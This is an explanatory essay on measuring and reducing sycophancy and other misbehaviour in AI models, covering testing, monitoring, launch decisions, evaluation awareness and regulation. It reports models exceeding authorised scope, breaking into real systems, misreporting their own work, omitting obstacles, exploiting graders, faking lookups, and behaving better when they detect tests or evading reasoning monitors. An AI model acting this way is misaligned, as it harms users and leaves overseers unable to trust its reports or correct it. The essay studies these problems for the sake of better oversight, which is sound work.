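Expert testers can object to something they can't name, as OpenAI's did with HH, but they are much worse at judging frequency. If flattery appears in 5% of one version's conversations and 7% of another's, a tester who reads 50 from each would expect to see it two or three times in the first and three or four times in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the versions apart.

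A convincing model can also mislead a human reader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark that tempts models to cheat at programming tasks. An automated grader marked some attempts as cheating. The researcher skimmed them and suspected that the grader was faulty, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

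### Monitoring real use

Some faults appear only when real people use a model, often for months. OpenAI measured sycophancy in ChatGPT conversations after it introduced GPT-5. It reported preliminary results showing that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This is better evidence than a laboratory test, though OpenAI defined sycophancy itself and chose the software that identified it.

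Monitoring at this scale can easily miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's internal records, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator.

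Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first step worked because a break-in leaves a trace that software can find. A developer looking for flattery, which leaves no such trace, would need to have an AI model read every conversation in full, or settle for a sample.

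Companies that monitor agents often have one AI model check another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening in new models.

### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

Before the GPT-4o update, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to decide on a release. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release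 process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

These were promises about what the company would do when its own staff disagreed with its figures, so outsiders can rarely check them. The clearest public case came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, the following month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations,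 one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI therefore kept the first promise at least once, when it stopped a major launch over a behaviour problem at an obvious commercial cost. But this decision was easier than the one in April 2025 because GPT-6.1 Astra had failed formal tests. Those tests had found nothing wrong with HH, and only a few people's impressions counted against it. There is no public case yet of OpenAI withholding a model because its experts had a bad feeling about it, when users liked the model and it had passed every test.

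The timing also favoured caution. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. It is less clear whether the company would hold back a model because it flattered users in a quieter week, while a rival was gaining users.

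OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar problem, as that model reported its own actions inaccurately. This time the company released the model and added instructions to Codex that it says substantially reduce the omissions. OpenAI therefore decides how serious a behaviour problem must be to block a launch.

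### Models that notice tests

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users, and that assumption is getting weaker. In 96% of cases in one AI Security Institute trial, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

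Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of the conversations it thinks are real and 2% of those it thinks are tests. If it correctly identifies 90% of tests, the laboratory will measure a flattery rate of 3.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate for users will be about 19%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 3.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 19%.

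Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic tries to measure whether it does with tools that read the model's internal activity. An investigator examines each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much test awareness shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness is linked to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

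The 43% and the 96% are compatible, since a model can wonder whether it is in a test without acting on it, and the two organisations used different scenarios. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report in which direction, or by how much, this awareness changed the model's choices. A model that becomes a little more formal in tests is a much smaller problem than one that becomes honest only in tests. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it is being tested, so the size of the difference also indicates whether that part of its training worked.

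In a small experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one programming task that tempted models to do so. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

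These figures come from a single environment, picked because it had shown the most telling change in earlier work, and the author calls the results very tentative. They fit another of the post's findings. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across the whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it still exploited a weak scoring system in an ordinary programming task where nothing looked like a trap. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps.

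A model that recognises a test can also make a measurement of its ability unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for hard-to-find facts, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by sending auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Making test environments more realistic can also help, since inconsistent data or tool results can reveal a test.

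Laboratories can also build tests from real conversations. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness* (2025), OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations from which the company had removed identifying details, deleted the last reply, and had a new model write its own. Models recognised these conversations as tests much less often than conventional ones. The researchers also found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had looked something up. Because the real user can't react to the new reply, the method shows how a model answers a user once but not how the two would influence each other over the next fifty messages.

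### When tests select for appearances

Even developers who never train a model on their tests use the tests to decide which versions to keep. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines the effect of this selection over many simulated generations. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one score for how good it looks in tests and another for how much good it does. A belief that looks good but does harm counts as deceptive. Models that do better in tests pass their beliefs on to more of the next generation.

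If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation ρ between them, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when tests are unrelated to real value, 10% when the correlation is 0.8, and zero when it is perfect. In Eicher's simplest simulation, selection by tests unrelated to real value raised this share from 25% to about 35%, because beliefs that looked bad died out whether or not they did harm. Stricter selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed its final makeup. Better tests did change the final makeup, and no deceptive beliefs survived when the correlation was perfect.

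In a second version, beliefs came in three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs looked equally good in tests, while neutral beliefs looked worse. When 10% of beliefs were deceptive at the start, about 32% of the surviving beliefs were.

Part of that increase occurs simply because selection removes other beliefs. If the other 90% is half benign and half neutral, and selection removes every neutral belief, the deceptive cluster's share rises from 10% to 18% (10 out of 55). Some of the rest may come from how Eicher counts. The final figure includes any belief that looks good and does harm, even one from the neutral cluster, so the starting figure would have been higher than 10% under the same definition.

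In the simulation, which contains no language models, deceptive beliefs survive because the test can't distinguish them from good ones, not because they hide on purpose. That alone is a problem for a developer, because an adviser that is candid only when a conversation looks like a test will pass the same tests as one that is always candid. Eicher found that deception fell significantly, with no loss of test performance, only when three things happened together: evaluators became better at recognising real value, they replaced old questions with new ones aimed at beliefs common among successful models, and new beliefs kept entering the population. If a developer kept using a sycophancy test from 2025 unchanged, it would therefore become less informative with every model it helped to choose.

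### Correcting rewards, data and prompts

The most direct way to correct unwanted flattery is to change the reward. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations like those in ordinary use and used the scores as a reward signal. The measured drops in sycophancy, both in OpenAI's test and in real use, are the largest for any correction described here. The new reward probably caused much of the drop, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and the figures can't separate their effects. Less sycophancy also didn't mean that users were content, as the #keep4o protests showed.

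Laboratories can rebalance the data by changing the comparisons used to train the reward model or the examples used to train the model itself. The Meta team didn't test its proposal to balance valid and invalid claims. The nearest evidence comes from an older Google experiment, *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), which fine-tuned models on claims whose truth was unrelated to the opinion of the user who mentioned them. This made the models roughly 5% to 10% less likely to repeat a user's view on questions without a correct answer. The effect is modest, but the data were cheap to make and the training was short.

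Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to limit how much a model learned an unwanted trait, such as flattery. While fine-tuning the model on data that would normally teach the trait, they added the trait's vector to the model's activations. Because the vector already supplied the flattery, the weights needed to change less to match the flattering examples. When the researchers removed the vector after training, the model flattered less than it otherwise would have. This preserved general knowledge better than subtracting the vector from a model that had already learned to flatter. Like activation capping, the method isn't known to work in a large commercial product.

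Prompts are a faster but weaker correction, and the most obvious instruction isn't always the best one. *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models are more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions, and that sycophancy increases with how certain the user sounds. Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. For example, a chatbot told "my café will be full from the first week" would first restate this as "Will this café be full from the first week?" and then answer the question.

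Correcting a fault with a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the fault returns wherever the prompt is missing, such as in another company's application. Prompts are therefore useful while a developer prepares new training, but risky if the developer then decides the training is no longer urgent.

### Asking people later

Ratings favour flattery partly because people give them before they know how things turned out. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction but hasn't published any results. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested a version of the idea in *RLHS* (2025), using chatbots that advise shoppers. When they trained a model on ratings given straight after the advice, it learned to make customers optimistic, for instance by glossing over a product's missing feature. They trained another model on ratings given after a simulation showed what the customer would get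 by following the advice. Human participants achieved their goals more often with the second model and were more satisfied with it, although all its training feedback was simulated.

This method is better than counting return visits, but it works best where the outcome is clear. A shopper soon knows whether a television has the promised feature, and a simulation can predict this even sooner. The café owner might need a year to find out, and someone who followed a chatbot's advice to break with a friend may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Developers would also have to trust a simulation to predict those outcomes, and an overly optimistic one would lead the model to flatter users again.

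### Asking the public to judge

A developer can also ask people how a model should behave instead of whether they liked an answer. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective Alignment*, based on a survey of more than 1,000 people in many countries. Participants ranked answers to contested prompts and explained their choices, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those its Model Spec implied. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI decided whether to revise it, changing some passages and leaving others alone. In January 2026, it released CoVal, a dataset that includes people's rankings and the criteria they used. An AI judge can apply such criteria to answers that no participant has seen.

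Participants in these surveys judged answers to prompts they hadn't written. That should reduce one source of flattery, if Shapira and colleagues are right in their conjecture that people are most biased when they judge replies to their own beliefs. A stranger has little reason to want the café owner praised. But the participants also didn't know what the owner wanted, and each gave an opinion without hearing anyone else's, so the surveys were closer to a careful poll than to deliberation.

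In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers trained one model on the resulting public constitution and another on a constitution written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The project shows that public input can change a model's behaviour without harming its abilities. It doesn't show that public input would make a model more candid, because the researchers didn't focus on flattery.

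Public input is also slow and infrequent, while users produce millions of clicks every day. If a developer surveys the public once a year to revise its principles but trains on ratings every month, the ratings may still affect the model more. The surveys matter most if the developer uses them to decide which ratings to trust.

### Pressure from regulators

Regulators have begun to ask how companies make these decisions. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure the harm companion chatbots do to children and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents,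 safeguards and privacy, so flattery is at most a side issue. Axios (October 2026) reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic thought the inquiry might force it to change how it designs its models.

New York and California have laws on companion chatbots in force, and Washington State has one that takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | On dependence | On flattery |
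|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Reminds all users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human | Nothing |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Reminds known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Nothing |
| Washington's HB 2225, from January 2027 | Bars techniques that manipulate minors into staying or coming back | Counts excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use as one of these techniques |

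New York and California also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An early draft of California's law would have restricted rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, which keep people playing slot machines, but legislators removed that part. A reminder every three hours is easy to check but doesn't change the model's character. Washington's rule on praise does address character, but to enforce it someone will have to show what the company intended the praise to do, and a company that selected a flattering model through A/B tests may not have intended anything by it. The rule also protects only minors, so a chatbot could still tell an adult café owner that the plan is bold.
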